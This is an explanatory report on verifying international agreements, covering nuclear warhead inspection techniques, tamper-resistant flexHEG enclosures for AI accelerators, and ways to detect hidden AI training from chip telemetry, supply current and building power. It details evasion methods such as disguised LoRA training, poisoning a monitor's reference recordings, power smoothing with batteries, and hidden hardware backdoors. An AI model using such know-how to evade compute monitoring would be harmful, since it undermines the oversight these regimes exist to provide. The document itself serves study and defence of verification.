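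If a fake warhead lets 400 neutrons through, the host could hide the difference by preloading the detectors with only 600, which brings the total to the expected 1,000. To guard against this, the host prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly decides which set goes with the suspect warhead and which with a trusted reference. If the altered set goes with the reference, the total is 900 and the fraud is obvious. With two sets, one of them altered, the host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in a single round and about a one in a thousand chance of escaping it in ten independent rounds.

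### Electronics too old to contain a trap

Random selection works only if dismantling reveals the alteration, and a modern processor has billions of places to hide one. Kütt and Glaser therefore built their information barrier around the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s with 4,237 transistors. Nobody had yet thought of using it in a warhead inspection, so its designers could hardly have altered it to subvert one. Enthusiasts have also reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs and built a working copy out of separate transistors.

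The prototype is an Apple IIe home computer with two added circuit boards and an ordinary sodium iodide detector, a crystal that gives off light when a gamma ray hits it. Thorium welding rods around the crystal emit gamma rays of a known energy, which are used for calibration. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them by energy into 256 channels. It merges these channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with a template recorded from a trusted item. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

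In the test, a cobalt source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium beside it represented a fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly distinct. By the same reasoning as for the needle tests, 150 trials without an error show only that the error rate for each item is probably below 2%. Kütt and Glaser chose the pass mark arbitrarily, because two governments would have to negotiate a real one.

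Using a 1970s chip design guards against backdoors planted at the time, but a host could still put a modern chip in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy for comparing a chip with the known circuit, or methods for confirming the chip's age. Either should be far easier with 4,237 transistors than with billions.

### Testing a detector with random settings

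Vavrek and colleagues look for tampering without opening the equipment. They adapted fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to a program to find bugs. Before the equipment leaves for the host country, the inspector measures a known radioactive source many times with random settings and keeps the sequence of settings secret. When the equipment comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the results. This tests the detector, its electronics and its software together, so it can expose changes that a check of the source code would miss.

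Radioactive decay is random, so two honest measurements never match exactly. For each pair of spectra, which are counts of gamma rays at different energies, the group calculated

$$\frac{\chi^2}{\nu}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(p_j-p'_j)^2}{p_j+p'_j}$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* and *p*′*<sub>j</sub>* are the first and second counts in channel *j*, and there are *J* = 1,024 channels. Random variation alone gives a value of about 1. If one channel's count rose from 1,000 to 1,100, that channel would contribute 10,000/2,100, or about 4.8.

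The group tested a sodium iodide detector with a weak caesium source. They took 100 spectra of 30 seconds each and randomly varied the amplification and the length of the detector's pulses. They tried two attacks that change what a software library does while it is running, without altering the measurement program.

In the first attack, the host knows when the inspection will take place. Between 2 and 3 pm, the malicious code has a 10% chance of counting each gamma ray twice, so the host can remove a tenth of the warhead's nuclear material without lowering the reading. The inspector's random settings included the computer's clock, which he set to times between 1 and 4 pm. The code was therefore active during about a third of the tests, with no missing material to compensate for. With an alarm threshold of 2, the untampered system raised no alarms, and the tampered one raised 38 in 100 measurements.

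In the second attack, the code compares the total count with the expected one and adds or drops gamma rays to reduce the difference. Unusual detector settings also change the total, so they triggered the code. The group had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector had drifted more between the two sequences. The tampered system exceeded the threshold in 70 of 100 measurements, and the untampered system exceeded it once, in the first measurement after start-up.

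These results depend on the test triggering the attack. Suppose the code was active for only one hour of the year, and the inspector, not knowing which hour, set the clock to random times across the whole year. A hundred tests would miss that hour 99% of the time. He would need about 26,000 tests, or nine days of continuous measurement, for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Vavrek's group also describe code that activates only when it detects uranium or plutonium. Tests with caesium would never expose it, so inspectors might need to bring nuclear material for the test.

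The method also needs a baseline from before the host had the equipment. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) asked whether a second detector that never leaves the inspector's laboratory could provide this baseline. An inspector who hears of a new kind of attack could then run new tests on both detectors. The researchers compared three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them in use since at least 1985. The attack they tested was active only on Sundays and duplicated half of all gamma rays, compared with 10% in the earlier study.

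Untampered detectors differed so much that most comparisons gave values between about 3 and 15, and a fixed threshold no longer worked. When Li and colleagues plotted the values against the pulse length, the untampered measurements lay along a curve and the tampered ones clearly above it. They judged this by eye, so the study gives no false alarm rate or miss rate. It shows that a trusted twin can expose a large alteration, but an alteration of 10% might be indistinguishable from the scatter around the curve.

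### Watching a closed room with radio waves and mirrors

Tobisch's group tried to verify remotely, without trusted equipment on the site, that nobody had removed warheads from a store. Radio waves bounce around a closed room in a pattern that depends on everything in it, as they do inside a server's case. To prevent the host from replaying an old recording, the group added movable mirrors, so that the verifier can request a different arrangement for each measurement.

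The verifier visits once to install the mirrors and antennas. She sets the mirrors to many random combinations of angles, records the radio response to each, and keeps the list secret from the host. After the room is sealed, she regularly sends the host a combination from the list, and the host must set the mirrors and return the response within a short time. If the response matches her record closely enough, she accepts it and crosses that combination off. She can mix in random combinations whose responses she doesn't know, because the host can't tell which ones she can check.

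A list for a whole year is feasible. In the experiment, setting the mirrors and measuring the response took about 0.4 seconds for each question. Asking one checkable question an hour for a year requires 8,760 questions, which the verifier could record in about an hour. Asking one a minute would require 58 hours of recording.

The group built the system in a steel container 6 metres long, filled with empty steel drums. It had 20 aluminium mirrors, each with 200 positions, and measured the signal's strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz. Over four weeks, repeated responses to the same question differed much less than responses to different questions. Moving one drum by about a millimetre caused a change in the response more than three standard deviations above the usual variation. Moving it 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it.

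If the variation followed a normal distribution, an untouched room would exceed the threshold of three standard deviations about once in 740 questions, or twice a day at one question a minute. A verifier would therefore have to judge several responses together before accusing anyone.

Tobisch and colleagues considered four ways for the host to answer correctly after emptying the room:

- He could record every answer in advance. Neighbouring mirror positions give similar responses, so each mirror has only about 8 distinct positions, but 20 mirrors still allow 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take some 15 billion years.
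- He could build an identical room. The verifier can make this harder by bringing objects that are difficult to copy, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil.
- He could simulate the radio waves on a computer. The group estimated that this would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, a thousand times more than the largest simulations on supercomputers at the time.
- He could train a neural network to predict the answers.

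The last attack is the most worrying. The group trained several kinds of model on up to 1.28 million questions and answers. With 16 to 20 mirrors, the best neural network could not fool the verifier after training on a million examples, but its errors shrank steadily with more data. The group estimated that it would succeed against 16 mirrors after about 3 million examples, which would take about two weeks of continuous measurement to collect, and against 20 mirrors after about 11 million, which would take about eight weeks.

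The host is alone in the room, so he could leave everything in place for eight weeks, train his network and then take the warheads. The guarantee for 20 mirrors therefore expires unless the verifier limits how often the host can use the equipment. More mirrors would make it last longer, since the group found that the amount of data needed grows as a power of the number of mirrors. Extrapolating from the group's two estimates gives roughly eight years for 40 mirrors. That figure is uncertain because it rests on two rounded numbers, and better learning methods would shorten it.

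### From nuclear material to computing

Tobisch's group mention data centres as a possible use. The closest match to a warhead store would be a container of accelerators that a state has promised not to use. Unplugged chips do no computing, and nobody can plug them in elsewhere without moving them. The method is much less suited to a working data hall, because fans, technicians and repairs keep changing the radio response. It could also miss a chip being switched from permitted to forbidden work, since the switch need not move anything.

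Cameras also cannot show which program a data center is running. The IAEA can leave ten minutes between pictures in a nuclear storage hall because heavy material moves slowly and visibly, but a data center operator can start a forbidden program with one command, and the racks look the same before and after.

Nuclear and AI inspections differ most in what inspectors can do after a failure. If a seal on a store of uranium breaks, they can weigh the uranium and measure its radiation, and any missing material still exists somewhere. If the seal on the tray of accelerators breaks, they can check that all four chips are present and intact, but this won't show whether the chips spent three months training a model that someone has since taken away on a disk. Only independent readings from those months, such as cooling-water measurements, could help. Gaps in monitoring are therefore more serious for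 computing than for nuclear material, and an agreement that allowed six months of negotiation over a broken camera would be nearly worthless.

The methods for checking instruments apply better here, because a power meter, like a radiation detector, is a measuring device. The agency could bring ten identical meters, pick one at random and dismantle the rest. A processor as simple as the 6502 could read a meter once a minute, and both sides could examine it thoroughly. Before sealing the tray and again at each visit, inspectors could connect the meter to known loads in a secret random order and set its clock to random dates. If hidden code halves the readings every night between 2 and 3 am, tests at a hundred random times of day would trigger it at least once with a probability of about 98.6%. Like the secret heater signal, these tests would not reveal a separate, unmetered cable.

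## Protecting AI accelerators against physical tampering

Engineers have proposed real hardware that would do much the same job as the imaginary sealed tray. The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew out of an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains how states could use it to check each other's promises about AI, and a companion study by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering.

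A flexHEG device puts an accelerator and a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, inside a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor checks what the accelerator is doing against agreed rules. The enclosure is meant to stop anyone from disconnecting the guarantee processor or feeding it false data. The enclosure and guarantee processor work separately, so different parties could design and make them.

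### The guarantee processor

In its mildest form, the guarantee processor only signs statements. A developer could use these to show that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. Software could in principle do this alone with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true and reveal nothing more. IFP, a think tank in Washington, considers that such proofs still require far too much computation for AI, and points out that there are cheap ways to undermine monitoring that doesn't rest on secure hardware. In a stricter form, the guarantee processor also enforces the rules, for example by preventing a training run from continuing beyond an agreed size.

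Either way, it needs true information about the accelerator. For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that all data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The agency can then treat the accelerator as a black box, which helps if it doesn't trust the company that designed it. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. Nvidia's H100 accelerator exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours and can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. At about 75 operations per byte, encrypting all that traffic would take

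$$\frac{900\times10^{9}\times75}{1.98\times10^{15}}\approx3.4\%$$

of the chip's capacity, and perhaps less with dedicated circuits.

The most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can replace this component, and Amazon already uses its own version as a security boundary. However, accelerators in the same rack communicate over faster links that bypass it. An operator could use those links to join two groups of accelerators it had declared separate, so the enclosure would have to cover the links too. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, these links run from every tray to switches elsewhere in the rack.

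The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator if it repeats only a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 identical computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could check roughly one calculation in 192. It would miss a single false entry in the developer's log 99.5% of the time. But the chance of it missing all of a thousand false entries is (191/192)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.5%.

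### Chip, board, tray or rack

An enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne find that larger enclosures are quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator, but they are harder to maintain and give a successful attacker access to more hardware.

| Enclosure around | Attack surface | Maintenance | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
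| Chip | Smallest. An attacker probably needs a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale, and gains one accelerator | Technicians replace the whole chip | Longest, because the manufacturer has to build it in |
| Board | Small, but with connectors to protect. An attacker gains one or two accelerators | Technicians replace the whole board | Long, because each board needs its own design |
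| Tray | Larger, with openings for power, data and cooling. An attacker gains about four accelerators | One fault can put the whole tray out of use | Shorter, because trays have standard dimensions |
| Rack | Largest. An attacker gains up to 72 accelerators | Faults are frequent, so the rack needs spares or regular opening | Shortest |

Meta's report on its Llama 3 language model, cited by Petrie and Aarne, gives an idea of the scale of the maintenance problem. Meta trained the model on 16,000 accelerators. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware faults. That is at most about 363 faults in 2,367 accelerator-years, or 0.15 per accelerator per year. At this rate, a tray of four accelerators would have a fault about every 20 months, and a rack of 72 would have one almost every month.

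Many of these faults probably didn't require opening any hardware, since a restart may be enough or the fault may be in a cable. But if each fault destroyed an accelerator, a rack sealed for three years would lose more than a third of its chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. This is easier in the NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's systems, where they form a grid and a dead chip disrupts the routes around it.

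An enclosure could also use several layers. A rack-sized case would make it hard to get a focused ion beam near the chip, and a chip-sized enclosure would still protect the chip if someone opened the rack for repairs.

### Getting the heat out

Good tamper-resistant enclosures already exist for other hardware. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices from IBM and Private Machines with the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4. Nobody had publicly broken them, but their makers publish little about how the protection works. These devices protect small amounts of secret data, and none has to dissipate the 1,200 watts of heat that a B200 accelerator can produce.

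One option is to put the protective cover between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across a cover of thickness *d* and area *A* is

$$\Delta T=\frac{P\,d}{k\,A}$$

where *P* is the power and *k* measures how well the material conducts heat. Suppose the chip has a face of 16 square centimetres and the cover is a quarter of a millimetre thick, like the capacitive cover that Immler's group tested. A typical plastic has a *k* of about 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin, so the chip would have to be about 940 degrees hotter than the cooler. A ceramic that conducts a hundred times better would reduce this to about 9 degrees, but then someone has to build fine electrodes or a mesh into the ceramic.

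The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and carry the heat out through the wall. If air cools the four accelerators in the tray and warms by 15 degrees on the way through, the tray needs about 265 litres of air a second. At 5 metres per second, that takes openings with a total area of about 530 square centimetres, nearly the size of an A4 sheet. Water that warms by 10 degrees and flows at 2 metres per second could carry the same heat through a pipe less than 9 mm wide, though that is still wide enough for a probe.

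Petrie and Aarne propose filling air openings with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio waves to detect whether anyone has disturbed it. A similar barrier could protect a coolant pipe. A better design would circulate the coolant inside the enclosure in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe leads from the outside to the chips. Power and data cables would still have to pass through the wall.

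Heat also makes tampering harder to detect, as the tests of capacitive covers showed, and an accelerator's temperature can change quickly when a job starts or stops.

These ideas have had little testing on accelerators. The only flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes high-resolution power measurements, and they report no attacks on a sealed accelerator. The enclosure tests by Immler, Staat and Shaygan Tabar used a small module, an empty box, a server and a desktop computer, so they don't show how a liquid-cooled rack would perform. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered the weaknesses of existing protection for flexHEG. According to its abstract, attackers with unlimited time can image or modify a chip and read secrets while it runs.

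### AMD's protected chips

The closest commercial product to a chip-level enclosure is AMD's Versal TR family, announced in autumn 2026. Each of the family's three chips has a second piece of silicon on its back that senses attacks. The chips combine processors with programmable logic and are meant for uses such as defence, finance and networking, so they don't compete with the large accelerators in AI data centres.

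TechRadar adds that the second piece covers the entire back and has a "cryptographic binding" to the main chip. AMD hasn't explained the term, but it may mean that an attacker can't substitute another sensor. The chips also have a new detector for voltage glitches, which are brief disturbances of the power supply that can make a processor skip a security check. The detector can catch a glitch that hits two supply lines at once.

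Silicon suits such a cover because it conducts heat well. With a *k* of about 100, a quarter-millimetre layer would add only about 2 degrees in the example above, plus whatever the bond between the two pieces adds. So the heat problem may be solvable at chip level, although nobody has shown this for a 1,200-watt accelerator. Each Versal TR chip also fits the same circuit board as an unprotected version already on sale, so customers can design their products before the protected chips arrive.

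The protection applies only to the physical attacks that AMD specifies. AMD says the product documentation sets out the threat model and limitations, but the public product page doesn't link to that documentation. The announcement doesn't change the threat model for AMD's server processors, which still excludes interposers and similar physical attacks.

### How long protection would take

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that building flexHEG hardware into all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they expect a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if work started in October 2026, those chips would stop being useful for that purpose between mid-2030 and autumn 2034.

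The older chips would still exist at that point. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If this continued and every new chip had protection, the unprotected chips would make up 1/2.3<sup>2.7</sup>, or about 11%, of the total after 2.7 years and about 4% after 3.9 years. With slower growth, their share would fall more slowly. Any that still worked could do as much computing as before, so an agreement would have to keep track of them too.

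Fitting protection to existing accelerators should be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a complete system could be in use within 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward, and a basic tamper-evident enclosure within 1 to 3 years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expecting that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

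O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists cost, the time needed for large-scale deployment, and robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as open challenges. Petrie and Immler are both co-authors, so this isn't simply a dispute between supporters and sceptics.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher and Thiergart estimate two years to reach a tested design, whereas the 7.9-year estimate covers the time until unprotected chips have become unimportant. The estimates also depend on the adversary. Seals, cameras and random inspections against a covert operator could plausibly be ready in a few years, since they use existing technology. An enclosure that destroys an accelerator before a state's engineers can prevent it is much harder to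 build, and Petrie and Aarne suggest making it a separate project, perhaps for governments with access to classified research.

Later developments support the slower estimates. TEE.fail weakened the case for relying on existing trusted execution environments in the meantime, and the first samples of AMD's protected chips will arrive only in the second half of 2027. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for anything much beyond seals and cameras.

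### Opening a random sample

Inspectors can't examine every tamper-evident enclosure in a large data centre, so they have to take a sample. Suppose the developer has altered a fraction *p* of its devices, and an examination recognises an altered device with probability *q*. If the inspectors open *n* devices at random from a large inventory, the chance of finding at least one altered device is about

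$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

If the developer has altered 1% of the devices and the inspectors recognise every altered device they open, opening 300 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the altered devices they open, the chance falls to 78%, and they have to open about 600 to restore it to 95%. If the developer has found an alteration that the inspectors can't recognise, *q* is zero and no sample is large enough.

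Smaller violations are harder to find. If an operator alters 100 of 100,000 accelerators, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 74% chance of missing all the altered ones, even if their examinations are perfect. They would need to open about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The harm depends on what the operator can do with 100 accelerators. They are far too few for a very large training run, but stealing a model may take only one.

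The calculation also assumes that the sample is drawn at random from a complete inventory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could report altered devices as "lost". Suppose a developer with 100,000 accelerators has altered 1,000 of them and reports 900 of those missing. Only 100 altered devices are left for the inspectors to find, so the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to about 26%. The agency should therefore draw the sample from the manufacturer's sales records and treat a missing device as altered until the developer accounts for it.

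Neither side should choose the sample alone. Each could seal a secret number in an envelope before either envelope is opened, and the sum of the two numbers could determine which devices to examine. The developer also must not have time to replace the chosen devices, so inspectors need to control the building's exits before they open the envelopes.

Large enclosures make sampling less efficient. At 72 per rack, the same 100,000 accelerators fill about 1,390 racks. If the developer has altered 14 of those racks, again about 1%, inspectors have to open about 270 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. That is nearly a fifth of the data centre, compared with 0.3% of the accelerators when each has its own enclosure. Inspections are therefore much more disruptive with rack enclosures, although these are quicker to deploy.

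### What a false alarm costs

Random inspections don't stop an overt operator, who has already decided to leave the agreement. Only disabling the accelerators does, but then every false alarm destroys working hardware. If 100,000 accelerators each have one false alarm per 1,000 device-years, the expected loss is

$$100{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=100\ \text{accelerators a year}$$

| Response | Result of 100 false alarms | Effect on a covert operator | Effect on an outside thief | Effect on an overt operator |
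|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 investigations | Exposes him if the message gets out | May come too late | None |
| Key erasure | 100 devices need new keys, installed under supervision | Exposes him because signed messages stop | Protects keys and encrypted data if it is fast enough | Little, because the chips can still compute |
| Permanent disablement | 100 accelerators destroyed | Exposes him and destroys the chip | Protects data only if the device also erases it | Stops him if it is fast enough |

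A loss of 100 accelerators is 0.1% of the total. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, and the accelerators in Meta's training run had hardware faults far more often than once in 1,000 years. But a detector this reliable is difficult to build. A device that checks itself once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year, so to average one false alarm in 1,000 years, it must have no more than one in 526 million checks. At the earlier example's rate of one in a million, about 41% of the accelerators would destroy themselves in the first year.

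Testing the detector would also take a long time. To show with 95% confidence that it has no more than one false alarm per 1,000 device-years, engineers would need about 3,000 device-years without one, such as 3,000 enclosures running for a year. Even that wouldn't rule out a shared cause triggering false alarms in many devices at once. If a cooling failure overheated 10,000 accelerators and their detectors treated this as an attack, a data centre could lose all of them in an afternoon, even though a rate of one per 1,000 device-years would predict only about ten false alarms a year.

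Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable an accelerator. A large capacitor could apply an excessive voltage to it, which would work with existing chips. Manufacturers could also embed thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, but they would have to design the chip around them. A more experimental method is to ignite nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the surface of the chip.

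A gentler method is to encrypt the firmware, the basic software the accelerator needs to run, with a key that depends on an intact enclosure. Opening the enclosure then disables the chip without damaging it, and a trusted technician could restore it after a false alarm. But an attacker needs only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to restart all their accelerators, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

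### Misuse, hidden control and sabotage

Hardware that can check and stop other people's computing could also be used for oppression. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments might use it to extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse" in a worldwide system. They reply that every rule could require approval from several major states, which would make it hard for any one of them to pursue its own political aims. They also argue that devices that only verify claims give states no new coercive power. That argument is weaker for surveillance, because governments may monitor more if hardware makes it cheap and reliable.

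If multilateral approval requires signatures from *k* of *n* states to change the rules, any *n* − *k* + 1 states can block a change by refusing to sign. This is harmless if the old rules remain in force. However, Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could have to install an update regularly, for instance every three months, or stop working. If each update needed signatures from four of five states, any two states could shut down every accelerator by withholding theirs.

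Petrie and Aarne would allow different signature thresholds for different kinds of update. If a routine renewal needed only two signatures, four of the five states would have to refuse before the chips stopped. Another safeguard is a slower operating mode that nobody can revoke, but fixing a security flaw in that mode would require the owner's cooperation.

A manufacturer, or a state that influences one, might also hide a way to spy on the chips or control them. In a recorded talk, *flexHEG*, Davidad presents the design as protecting hardware without enabling covert surveillance. To make this credible, Petrie and Aarne want to publish the guarantee processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest taking a majority vote among three processors from different manufacturers, so that a single compromised processor can't determine the result.

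These measures suit a small guarantee processor, but the accelerator beside it is far more complex and its design is usually secret. The enclosure could also contain a deliberate flaw. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that helps design an enclosure and makes it vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. They concede that such flaws may be very difficult to guard against.

A backdoor could also sabotage a rival by shutting down its accelerators on a signal or at a set time, or by introducing small errors that slow its research. An enclosure that can destroy its contents makes a shutdown attack easier. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose keeping tamper detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction over the network.

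This should stop a hacker abroad if there is no hidden connection. It doesn't stop a saboteur in the building who drills into a case, or a manufacturer who hides a timer in the response circuit. A state that fears sabotage more than open violation of an agreement would do better with devices that raise an alarm and erase their keys, even though these can't stop an operator from openly breaking the agreement and using the chips.

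## Measuring what an AI data centre does and where its chips are

Protected accelerators are still years away, but engineers could add instruments to existing data centres sooner, without redesigning the chips or trusting what the chips report. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the agency's task into checking that the chips did the work the developer declared and checking that no chips anywhere did forbidden work it didn't declare.

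The most important distinction is usually between training, which changes a model's weights, and inference, which uses a finished model to answer requests. An agreement might let a data centre run inference for its customers but forbid it to train a larger model.

### Recording the traffic between chips

A network tap copies data as it passes between accelerators. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so this traffic is a detailed record of the computation. It also contains the model, which the developer won't show to a foreign agency.

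The tap can get around this by committing to the traffic. It computes a short fingerprint of each block of data, mixed with a random number to stop anyone guessing the data, and signs the fingerprint and the time. The developer keeps the data. Months later, the agency picks some blocks at random, and the developer gives the data and the program to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have inspected and guard together. The cluster checks the data against the fingerprints, repeats the calculation, and reports to the agency only whether the results agree.

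Repeating a computation honestly may not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, since the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Accelerators don't always add numbers in the same order, so the last digits of their results can vary. The developer can fix the order, though this would probably slow the computation. Alternatively, the cluster can accept small differences, but a cheat could use them to hide data. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

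A developer can also bypass the tap with another cable, or declare a program that secretly contains forbidden training. Recomputation won't detect the hidden training, because the declared program did run. Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems, along with the analysis of tapped traffic.

A simpler use of the network, which Scher and Thiergart find especially promising, is to limit how fast data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 accelerators. Text needs very little capacity. At 4 bytes per token (a word or part of one), 100,000 tokens a second take only 0.4 megabytes a second. But training a model with 100 billion weights across groups, at 2 bytes per weight, requires exchanging about 200 gigabytes of updates at a time, which would take more than two days at 1 megabyte a second. The limit doesn't stop a group from training a smaller model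 by itself, and newer training methods that exchange less data would weaken it.

### What the chip reports about itself

Nvidia's accelerators continuously report their power, temperature, memory use and similar measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other runs as training.

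When violations are rare, that error rate can make most flags false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were forbidden training, the classifier would flag about 10 forbidden jobs and 306 permitted ones. A flag is therefore grounds for investigating a job, for instance by recomputing part of it, but not for accusing anyone.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 families of disguise, such as padding the training with idle time or making it resemble cryptocurrency mining. For each family, they trained the classifier on the other 19 and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but it fell to about 43% for the hardest disguise, which combined low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with large amounts of ordinary inference. LoRA trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights.

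These results assume that nobody has falsified the counter readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay those from an authorised job while running a hidden one. Counters therefore suit a cloud company monitoring its customers much better than a state monitoring another state's data centre.

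### Measuring current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 accelerator to sense changes in the current without touching the wire. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training stood out mainly because the power dips briefly at the end of each step, when the chip rewrites the weights, which probably depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

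The four disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. For every disguise except diluted LoRA, a classifier trained on the other three detected it at least 99% of the time. The classifier detected diluted LoRA only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but a separate rule that checks for the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

These classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work, so a new disguise may defeat them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. The monitor learned from the supply current of an H200 that was idle or running inference with a small model. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within the declared inference, typically after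 3 seconds.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would raise more than 1,100 alarms an hour. The chip ran inference for only about half an hour of this time and was idle for the rest. That half hour produced no alarms, but it is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour.

The developer can attack this method while the agency is recording the permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of 340 reference windows exceeded it. Adding 18 windows of training makes them

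$$\frac{18}{340+18}\approx5.03\%$$

of the reference, and the threshold rises to the level of the training itself. In the experiment, this reduced detection of the hardest disguise to zero without causing any alarms on permitted work. Running ordinary training as a test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it.

The agency therefore has to control the chip while it records the reference, and later test the monitor on both obvious and disguised training. It also needs recordings from several days. In a rougher check, Kimpson found that a reference from a single session flagged 29% of honest inference on other days.

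### One meter for the whole building

A probe on every accelerator would be expensive and intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on a building's power supply would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators calculate and then exchange results in step, so their total power rises and falls about once a second. In the group's model, inference has no such regular rhythm.

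The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If each training step lasts one second, every one-second average covers a complete step and gives the same value, so the rhythm of the steps disappears. Cooling meters can't show this rhythm either, because water and metal smooth out rapid changes in heat, but their readings can still be used to check the total energy, as in the heat balance described earlier.

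The rhythm also drifts when a chip slows down. Kimpson's group adapted a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency gradually changes. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. However, all the power data came from a simulation rather than measurements of a real building, and the group used its own model of inference.

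The best of their disguises, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. When the group combined a whole day's windows, they still caught 87% of the runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. That would deter a company with tight margins, but a government with spare accelerators might accept it.

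The group didn't simulate a developer who smooths the power with a battery or capacitor. Suppose a cluster draws 100 megawatts for two thirds of each second and 70 megawatts for the remaining third. The average is 90 megawatts, so the store has to supply 10 megawatts for two thirds of a second:

$$10\ \text{MW}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\ \text{s}\approx6.7\ \text{MJ}\approx1.9\ \text{kWh}$$

That is a small amount of energy, but the store has to absorb 20 megawatts while recharging and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day. Operators may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting another meter between the store and the accelerators. If the store is inside the racks, the agency has to put its meters there too.

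### How much work a power reading can hide

Even a perfect meter gives only a loose limit on the amount of computing, because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors. An 8-bit operation could add as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the chip performs these twice as fast.

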